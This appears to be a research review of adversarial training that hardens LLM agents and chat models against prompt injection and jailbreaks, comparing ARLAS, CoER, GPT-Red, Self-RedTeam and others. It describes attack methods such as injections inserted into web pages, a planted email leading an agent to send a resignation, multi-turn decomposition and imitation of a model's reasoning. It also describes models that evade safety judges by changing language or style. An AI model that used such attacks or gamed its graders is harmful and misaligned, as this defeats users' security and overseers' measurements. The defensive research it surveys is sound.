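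When the defender is an agent, the attacker controls part of its environment, such as a web page, instead of talking to it directly. The defender still has to finish the user's task, so it can't simply refuse, and it can't ignore the page because the task requires facts and buttons on it. But the outcome is often easier to judge than in a chat, because a program can check whether the agent sent a password without having to decide whether a reply was harmful.

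Adversarial training has made small agents harder to hijack, but it often helps much less when the attacks or tasks come from outside the training game.

### ARLAS: a web agent against its past attackers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, trained an attacker and an agent as separate models. They tried their method, ARLAS, on Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights and on Qwen3 with 14 billion. They trained the models in BrowserGym, a collection of web tasks that presents pages as simplified text.

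The agent's instructions include invented personal details, such as an address and a password. At each step the attacker reads the page and writes an injection, which the environment inserts at a random line. The agent then chooses an action, such as filling in a box. An episode lasts at most five steps, and both players receive their rewards at the end:

| How the episode ends | Attacker | Agent |
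|---|---|---|
| The agent passes private details to a tool | +1 | −1 |
| The agent completes the task without a leak | −1 | +1 |
| The agent fails the task or runs out of steps | −1 | −1 |

Both players lose in the last row, so the game isn't strictly zero-sum, although Wang and colleagues call it that. This exception is useful because the attacker can't win just by making the page too confusing to use.

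However, the agent's rewards have a weakness, because a leak earns the same −1 as an unfinished task. Suppose an agent suspects an attack, and carrying on would complete the task safely with probability $p$ and leak the details with probability $1-p$. Carrying on earns $2p-1$ on average and stopping earns −1, so the agent gets more reward by carrying on, however small its chance of success.

The original models rarely succeeded in either role, so larger models from the same two families played 10,000 episodes, and each player learned to imitate the successful episodes before reinforcement learning began. During reinforcement learning, the agent trained against attackers drawn at random from all versions so far, so that it would not forget how to resist old attacks. The attacker trained against only the newest agent, which pushed it to look for new weaknesses. This population is simpler than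 the one in GRTS because every stored attacker is equally likely to be chosen and there is no payoff table to solve.

Wang and colleagues tested the Gemma agents on tasks they had not trained on. The "strongest attacker" here is the one from the full ARLAS run:

| Agent | Leaks, strongest attacker | Leaks, average over four attackers | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, strongest attacker |
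|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55% | 19% | 38% | 15% |
| Trained on tasks without attacks | 48% | 19% | 59% | 26% |
| Trained against a frozen attacker | 39% | 15% | 57% | 34% |
| Trained against the newest attacker only | 41% | 15% | 55% | 33% |
| ARLAS | 34% | 12% | 56% | 35% |

Practicing the tasks made the agent more capable but did not reduce its average leak rate. Training against attacks reduced the leak rate with little loss in completed tasks. The frozen attacker, which revised its failed attempts without changing its weights, was about as useful for training as a learning attacker without a population.

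The population seems to give a real but modest benefit. The ARLAS agent had practised against earlier versions of the strongest attacker, which came from the same run, so that column favours ARLAS. But the ARLAS agent also did better against the attacker from the run without a population, leaking in 6% of episodes, compared with 10% for the agent that had trained alongside that attacker.

Even with a population, the attacker improved faster than the agent. When Wang and colleagues paired players from the same stage of training, the leak rate rose from 22% after imitation to 37% at the end of training. The Qwen agent, which was harder to attack from the start, did not clearly benefit from training. The final Qwen attacker succeeded in 12% of episodes against the original agent and 17% against the fully trained one.

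Little of the protection carried over to AgentDojo, a benchmark with different tools and attacks. ARLAS lowered the attack success rate there from 6.3% to 5.4% for Gemma and from 1.6% to 1.4% for Qwen. The Gemma agent trained without the population had a rate of 6.6%, slightly worse than the original model.

### Attackers that revise their injections

In a longer task, an attacker may get several chances and learn from how the agent reacted to earlier ones. In *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the attacker sees the agent's visible actions and its own previous attempts before it writes the next injection. With this feedback, a trained attacker succeeded against the original agent in 38.8% of cases, compared with 29.6% when the researchers hid both the actions and the earlier attempts.

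Separate programs check whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent completed the task, because both can happen at once. An agent might buy the right item but also reveal a security code. The agent earns 1 for finishing safely, −0.2 for failing safely and −1 for any successful attack, so it has a reason to stop when it suspects an attack. In the example above, stopping is now better when $2p-1$ is below −0.2, that is, when the chance of finishing safely is below 40%.

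The agent was Qwen3.5 with 9 billion weights. Both players trained at the same time, against stored opponents as well as the current one. Afterwards, Zhang and colleagues used the stored attackers to attack two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and trained the agent to imitate 5,760 runs in which those teachers had completed their tasks safely. The last column of this table comes from AgentLAB, an outside benchmark on which GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks:

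| Agent | Attack success, own test | Tasks completed safely, own test | Attack success, AgentLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.3% | 39.6% | 37.4% |
| Trained on fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% | – |
| Joint training, current opponents only | 28.1% | 52.9% | – |
| Joint training with stored opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% | 15.8% |
| The same, then imitation of teachers | 0.2% | 76.2% | 14.1% |

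On the researchers' own test, most of the improvement came from imitation. An agent that skipped the game and imitated the same teachers under fixed attacks had a rate of 15.0%, lower than with joint training alone. Imitating teachers who had faced the game's attackers reduced the rate to 6.0%, and also starting from the jointly trained agent reduced it to 0.25%. The game therefore provided both a better starting point and examples of how to handle harder attacks.

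The results on AgentLAB were nearly the opposite. Joint training more than halved attack success there, and imitation lowered it by less than two further percentage points. So the 0.2% figure is a poor guide to how the agent would fare against an unfamiliar attacker. Zhang and colleagues also trained a new attacker against the finished agent, and it never succeeded in more than 0.6% of cases. But this attacker started from one of the game's own attackers, and they acknowledge that attackers built on other models could find weaknesses that theirs missed.

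### Playing inside a simulated web

Running thousands of attacked episodes on working websites is expensive. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the websites with a *world model*, a frozen language model that predicts the page that follows each action. The attacker requests an injection, and the world model writes it into the next page.

In the first stage of training, one model invents tasks and the agent, a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters, learns to solve them. The task writer gets the highest reward for tasks that the agent solves about half the time. In the second stage, the attacker and the agent take turns learning. The researchers replay a successful run up to the point of injection, and the attacker gets a reward only if the agent then fails. Rewarding every failure would credit the attacker for mistakes the agent would have made anyway.

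With no attack, the agent completed 81.3% of tasks after both stages, up from 74.9%. Against attackers from the training run, completion rose from 48.1% to 57.5%. Against Kimi-K3, a frontier model not used in training, it rose from 23.0% to 30.7%. Hashmi and colleagues describe that last gain as 33.6%, which is the relative increase.

These scores count completed tasks rather than obeyed injections, so they reflect both competence and resistance to attacks. About two thirds of the improvement against the training attackers came in the first stage, before the agent had faced any attacks. But attack training alone could produce a similar result, since an agent that skipped the first stage finished at 57.0%.

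*CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses a search instead of a learning attacker. GLM-5.2 proposed injections, and a tree search kept the promising ones. The researchers then retrained the agent on its failures in each round. The search favours attacks that take effect several steps after the agent reads them. When the researchers rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks in this style, with the same goals and positions, success against one existing guard rose from 8.3% to 54.2%. They report that CoDeL cut attack success from 36.4% to 4.2%.

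Other recent methods vary in which models they train and when. According to Hashmi and colleagues, DMAST trains an attacker and a web agent together through self-play, while WARD trains an attacker with a separate guard model. RETA first trains its attacker against a frozen agent, then trains the agent on the recorded attacks.

### What developers say they do

Developers' accounts matter because they concern models that people use, but the companies that trained the models also produced the figures.

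Wang and colleagues group Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) with methods that improve attacks by guided evolution, which repeatedly alters injections and keeps the better ones. They object that people still have to design the first injections and the kinds of alteration. The frozen attacker in their comparison is their own version of this approach, in which search improves the attacks but only the agent's weights change.

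In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described automated red teaming for the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker is trained with reinforcement learning. ITPro quotes the company as saying that it continuously trains updated agents against its best attacker, giving priority to attacks that currently work, so the attacker and the agent seem to learn in turn. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* recounts a demonstration in which a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

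OpenAI gave a much fuller account in July 2026 with *GPT-Red*. The attacker may change one tool response or a few unprivileged files. It can try drafts on the defender, study the results and revise, but only its final attack counts. An attack that breaks the rules earns no reward. The defender earns reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task. The attacker and defenders learn at the same time.

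GPT-5.6, the model that OpenAI released, learned from this game indirectly, by training on attacks that GPT-Red had generated, mixed with its other training tasks. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had supplied attacks for training OpenAI's models since GPT-5.2, and the company expects each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker in turn.

A smaller experiment supports the joint stage. Defenders that trained with a learning attacker improved faster and ended up more robust on held-out tests than defenders that faced frozen attackers. The tests used direct injections, where the attack arrives in a chat message, so they are weaker evidence about attacks hidden in web pages and files. Attackers trained alone did better against their own defender but worse against others.

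For indirect injections, OpenAI reports these results for GPT-5.6:

- GPT-Red's attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time in an internal version of a public 2025 competition.
- None of the human-written attacks from that competition succeeded, after the researchers corrected one grading error.
- On sets of stronger attacks, new datasets and an unfamiliar domain, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

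The human-written attacks are a useful outside check, but they were not written against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could adapt to the model, but it had also supplied the attacks used in training. OpenAI says its figures exclude other safeguards around the deployed system, so real attackers might succeed less often.

The attacker, GPT-Red, also worked outside training. After practising in a simulation, it attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its assigned goals, including cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents.

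*GPT-Red* mentions Anthropic only as an example of a more common approach, in which training rewards models for resisting attacks from people, prompted models or real incidents. It cites the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such training is not a game between two learners, because a prompted attacker doesn't learn.

### Easier to score, harder to learn from

Checking actions removes much of the guesswork in chat games, but a program checks only what its designer specified. ARLAS searches the agent's tool calls for the private details, so it could miss a password that the agent had encoded. OpenAI's attackers learned to exploit faulty checks. In one chat task that banned symbols and pictograms, an attacker won by asking for a reply in Chinese, because the checking program counted the characters as a violation.

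Rewards are also scarce when they arrive only at the end. ARLAS compares 16 episodes of the same task, so a group in which all 16 earn the same reward provides no training signal. If an agent completes a task 1% of the time, all 16 attempts will fail in 85% of groups. At a 20% success rate, all 16 will fail in only 3%. Wang and colleagues kept only tasks that a larger model could complete more than 20% of the time, because some BrowserGym pages lacked the information needed to finish the task. This filter probably also made all-failure groups rarer, though it may have removed some hard but solvable tasks. Yang and colleagues avoid relying on a single final reward by scoring each step for safety and progress, while Zhang and colleagues train a second model to estimate the final reward from any point in the episode.

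Longer episodes make it harder to tell which action caused a failure. OpenAI says its Atlas attacker can steer an agent through harmful workflows lasting tens or hundreds of steps. ARLAS stops after five steps and AdvSim2Real after twelve actions, so their results provide little evidence about attacks of that length.

These games take considerable computation at every model size. A single round of AdvSim2Real's first stage took almost 21 hours on two large graphics processors, although its agent has only 4 billion weights. GPT-Red took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

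Simulation avoids the need for working websites, but its mistakes become part of the training. Hashmi and colleagues tested the agents from their first training stage in a real browser, where a program checked the submitted forms. Success rose from 25.6% to 44.4%, so much of the skill carried over. But at the end of that stage, 36.4% of the runs without an attack still counted as successes in the simulation and failed in the browser. The researchers have not tested the attack-trained agents in a real browser.

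## How well do the trained defenders withstand attackers they have not met?

Adversarial training makes chat models harder to jailbreak with attacks they never saw in training. The protection is partial, though, and seems weakest in conversations with several turns. The measured protection also depends on how hard testers try to break the model.

### Four kinds of test

The easiest test is a fixed set of prompts. Every developer can run the same set, so it is useful for comparing models. But the prompts can't adapt to the defender. Many of HarmBench's stored attacks, for example, come from methods that searched for weaknesses in particular older models, and an attack tuned to one model may fail on another. In one experiment in *GPT-Red*, an attacker trained against nine frozen defenders, and the attacks it found against one did not always work on the other eight. A model can therefore pass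 a fixed test partly because the attacks were tuned to other models.

Existing automated attacks write new prompts for the defender being tested and use its replies to improve them. According to *GPT-Red*, an attacker that revised its attack after each reply succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts, and the gap widened as the number of attempts grew. Tests that use these existing attacks show how well the defender withstands known methods within a limited number of tries.

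Cross-play, which La Malfa and colleagues used on Self-RedTeam, pairs a defender with attackers it did not train against. It tests whether the defender has learned more than how to resist its own training partner. But a low attack success rate may just mean that the attacker learned methods suited to a different defender.

Only a new attacker trained against the finished, frozen defender comes close to the worst case that the games are meant to prepare defenders for. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Before training, it drew harmful replies on 33% of HarmBench requests, using one prompt for each. After training, it succeeded on 79.5%, so a tester who used only the untrained attacker would have missed more than half of the failures. The trained attacker also succeeded on 61% to 69% of the requests against three models it had never faced.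 But Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their own jointly trained defender on fixed prompts instead of training a new attacker against it.

Withstanding a new attacker doesn't prove that a defender is strong, because the attacker may have learned badly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

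### Self-RedTeam against automated attacks

Liu and colleagues tested their three Qwen2.5 models with three automated attacks:

- **PAIR** uses a language model to rewrite a single prompt after reading each reply, often succeeding in fewer than 20 tries.
- **AutoDAN** starts with a pool of readable prompts, then repeatedly combines and alters the most successful ones.
- **X-Teaming** spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking questions. In this test GPT-4o planned the conversations, and Qwen2.5-32B carried them out over three turns.

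The success rates before and after Self-RedTeam training were:

| Attack | 3B model | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 29.7% → 14.8% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 21.8% → 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 51.8% → 45.2% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 17.0% → 10.5% |
| X-Teaming | 88% → 62% | 88% → 80% | 76% → 66% |

All nine attack success rates fell, by an average of 31% relative to their values before training. On the 14B model, training halved PAIR's success rate but reduced X-Teaming's by only 13%.

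X-Teaming's figures are less precise because they come from only 50 harmful requests. Successful attacks fell from 38 to 33 on the 14B model and from 44 to 40 on the 7B model, and either drop could be due to chance. The drop on the 3B model, from 44 to 31, is less likely to be due to chance.

The training format may explain why X-Teaming remained so successful. In Self-RedTeam the attacker sends one prompt and the defender gives one reply, so the defender never practises noticing that a series of harmless questions adds up to a harmful one. Self-RedTeam's small gain in *MAGIC*'s test with longer conversations fits this explanation.

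But attacks over several turns are also stronger against models without such training. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared attackers limited to one prompt with attackers allowed up to five turns. The extra turns raised the attackers' success rate on HarmBench from 79.5% to 91.0% against GPT-4.1, and from 61.0% to 88.5% against Llama-3.1-8B.

X-Teaming also had ten plans for each request. If one successful plan is enough and every plan has the same independent chance of success, overall rates of 76% and 66% correspond to about 13% and 10% per plan, so training reduced the chance per plan by nearly a quarter. Repeated attempts can therefore hide some of the improvement, but they can't be the full explanation, because PAIR also makes them. Training one defender on single exchanges and another on whole conversations, with everything else the same, would show how much the format matters.

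The trained models resist unfamiliar attacks better than the original ones, but these tests also leave out the defender-only control, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from playing against a learning attacker. Ordinary safety training on fixed prompts might have produced much of it.

### What happened when rivals repeated the tests

Paulus and colleagues ran PAIR and two other attacks on Self-RedTeam and on their own method, AdvGame. TAP is similar to PAIR but explores several lines of rewriting at once. GCG adds an optimised string of odd characters to the request, and needs access to the defender's weights. These are the success rates:

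| Model | Attack | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TAP | 49.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GCG | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |

AdvGame was much better than Self-RedTeam at resisting readable attacks, but no better at resisting GCG, which still succeeded about a quarter of the time. Paulus and colleagues expected this limit. The ranking of two defenders can therefore depend on the kind of attack.

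Self-RedTeam's protection against PAIR was weaker here than in the original tests by Liu and colleagues. On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR's success rate fell by 17% in relative terms, compared with 39% in the original tests. Both teams used HarmBench's version of PAIR, but the untrained model failed 45.0% of the time in one set of tests and 30.5% in the other, so their set-ups must have differed.

Other tests reproduced the results on fixed prompts more closely, with some exceptions. On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, Self-RedTeam's relative reduction for Qwen2.5-7B was 43% in the original tests, 41% in those by Paulus and colleagues, 37% in *MAGIC*'s and 19% in those by La Malfa and colleagues. The original tests also showed a 43% reduction on the DAN persona prompts, but Paulus and colleagues found none.

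DAN may be difficult for these methods because its prompts look different from the attacks used in training. With a 7B attacker, Bullwinkel and colleagues reduced attack success by 63% on WildJailbreak but only 35% on DAN. They suggest the defender did worse on DAN because their attacker had come to frame requests in only a few ways.

All three re-tests of Self-RedTeam come from teams with competing methods, who had a reason to look for its weaknesses and less reason to get the best performance out of it. The re-tests are still useful because all three found that Self-RedTeam made the model safer on WildJailbreak.

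### How a judge's mistakes grow during training

A safety classifier can be accurate on ordinary text and still be a poor judge for a game. Suppose it misses 2% of harmful replies written in a normal style but 60% of those written as dialogue. If 1% of harmful replies are dialogues, it misses 2.6% overall. The defender gets the reward for a safe reply whenever the classifier misses a harmful one, so training can make dialogues more common. Once half of the harmful replies are dialogues, the same classifier misses 31%.

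Both players can find such weaknesses, so designers add rules to block the tricks they have thought of. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the defender no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request are non-Latin, because changing language was an easy way to evade the judge. In *GPT-Red*, the designers reject attacks that already contain the harmful material and ask only for something like a translation, because the reply could look very harmful to a judge even though the user would learn nothing new.

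Liu and colleagues offer three checks that Self-RedTeam's gains are more than a way of pleasing its training judge, WildGuard.

**Training with a different judge.** Qwen2.5-7B was trained with Qwen3Guard as judge, then scored with WildGuard. Eight of the 11 scores were better than when WildGuard was also the training judge. For example, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 44.1% of the time instead of 48.9%. The gains therefore don't depend on learning WildGuard's quirks. But one score stayed the same, and the two that got slightly worse were the only tests of whether the model answers harmless requests. The check also can't detect harmful replies that both classifiers miss.

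Two judges scored the automated attacks: HarmBench's classifier for PAIR and AutoDAN, and GPT-4o for X-Teaming. Neither was used in training, so the defender could not learn their weaknesses directly. It may still have learned a style that misleads many judges, such as surrounding harmful details with warnings. People would need to read a sample of the replies to rule this out.

**Benchmarks with their own labels.** Liu and colleagues say that XSTest, StrongREJECT, DAN and OR-Bench use predefined labels instead of a guard model. These labels can identify which *prompts* are harmful, which removes one source of error. But according to the paper's appendix, a classifier still decides whether each *reply* is harmful or a refusal. The researchers first cut the reply to 512 tokens, so a dangerous step later in a long answer would not count. They also say that Self-RedTeam improved on all four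 benchmarks, but Llama-3.1-8B's score on StrongREJECT, which measures safe replies to harmful requests, fell from 97.1% to 95.8%.

Together, the checks make it unlikely that WildGuard's errors explain the whole improvement. But none of them measures how often WildGuard misclassifies the trained attacker's prompts or the replies to them. Human annotators could measure this directly by labeling a random sample from late in training, including cases that WildGuard classified as safe.

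Comparing judges gives a rough idea of the possible error. On XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, Liu and colleagues found that the original Qwen2.5-7B answered 94.8%, while Paulus and colleagues found that it answered 82.4%. If both judges scored the same replies, they disagreed on at least 31, and at least one judge was wrong on 6% or more. The replies and definitions probably differed somewhat, but the 12.4-point gap is much larger than the change from Self-RedTeam training, which was 1.2 points in the first set of tests and 0.4 in the second.

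The *MAGIC* results suggest that training can make such disagreements worse. GPT-4o labelled about four times as many of Self-RedTeam's replies harmful as Qwen3Guard did. For the defender that had trained with Qwen3Guard as its judge, GPT-4o labelled seven times as many. These ratios are uncertain because they are based on small numbers of harmful replies.

### Small models, shared data and few runs

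Most of the evidence on chat jailbreaks comes from open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Self-RedTeam reduced PAIR's success rate by a relative 50% on the 3B model, 39% on the 7B and 51% on the 14B, which shows no clear trend with size. Three sizes from one model family are too few to predict the effect on a model many times larger, which might detect disguised requests better but also contain more information worth extracting.

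Some of the training and test data also come from related sources. Self-RedTeam takes its seed prompts from WildJailbreak, which also supplies two of Self-RedTeam's 11 fixed-prompt scores. Two more scores come from WildGuardTest, which belongs to the same project as the training judge. The test prompts differ from the training prompts, but they may share topics, styles and ideas about what counts as harmful. PAIR, AutoDAN and X-Teaming provide more independent evidence because they write new attacks, although they also start from a standard list of harmful requests.

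Repeated training runs are also rare. Liu and colleagues averaged three runs for their comparison of training judges, but did not report how much the runs varied on the automated attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their full method three times and found a standard deviation of 5.4 points on WildJailbreak and 5.8 on DAN. If other methods vary as much, a five-point difference between two single runs is weak evidence that one method is better. More runs should be feasible at this scale, since a Self-RedTeam experiment takes two to four hours on four Nvidia H200 chips.

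Over-refusal can also raise safety scores. PAIR, AutoDAN and X-Teaming are all used to elicit harmful responses, so a defender that refused every long or unusual prompt would score very well against them. Self-RedTeam's Qwen models still answer nearly all of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts, so over-refusal is unlikely to explain their gains on single prompts. A similar test for X-Teaming's multi-turn attacks would use harmless conversations that approach a sensitive subject gradually.

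The results for Llama are less reassuring. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B answered 93.6% of the disguised harmless prompts after Self-RedTeam training. When Paulus and colleagues trained their own copy with the published code, that copy answered only 72.8%. About half as many WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it, but it did no better on three other sets of attacks, and it wrote worse answers. The version that Liu and colleagues trained without ordinary instruction data also resisted more WildJailbreak attacks and wrote worse answers. Paulus and colleagues may have left that data out, or the method may give variable results on Llama. Either way, a developer who followed the published method could get a much less helpful model than the paper describes.

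The main evidence from a much larger model is OpenAI's own testing of GPT-5.6 in *GPT-Red*, which mostly covers prompt injection. Some of the attacks imitate the defender's private reasoning so that the defender mistakes the attacker's instructions for its own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. But GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same attacker, so this result shows that a large model can learn to resist a known type of attack but doesn't show that it would resist an unfamiliar one.

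OpenAI's recreation of the 2025 prompt-injection competition was a harder test, because GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6. But GPT-Red's weights stayed fixed, so the test did not include a new attacker trained to beat GPT-5.6. *GPT-Red* reports that the attacker has had less training on multi-turn conversations and on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. The smaller models' results most need checking at scale in these two areas. The paper says OpenAI measured over-refusal, but its main results give no figures for it.
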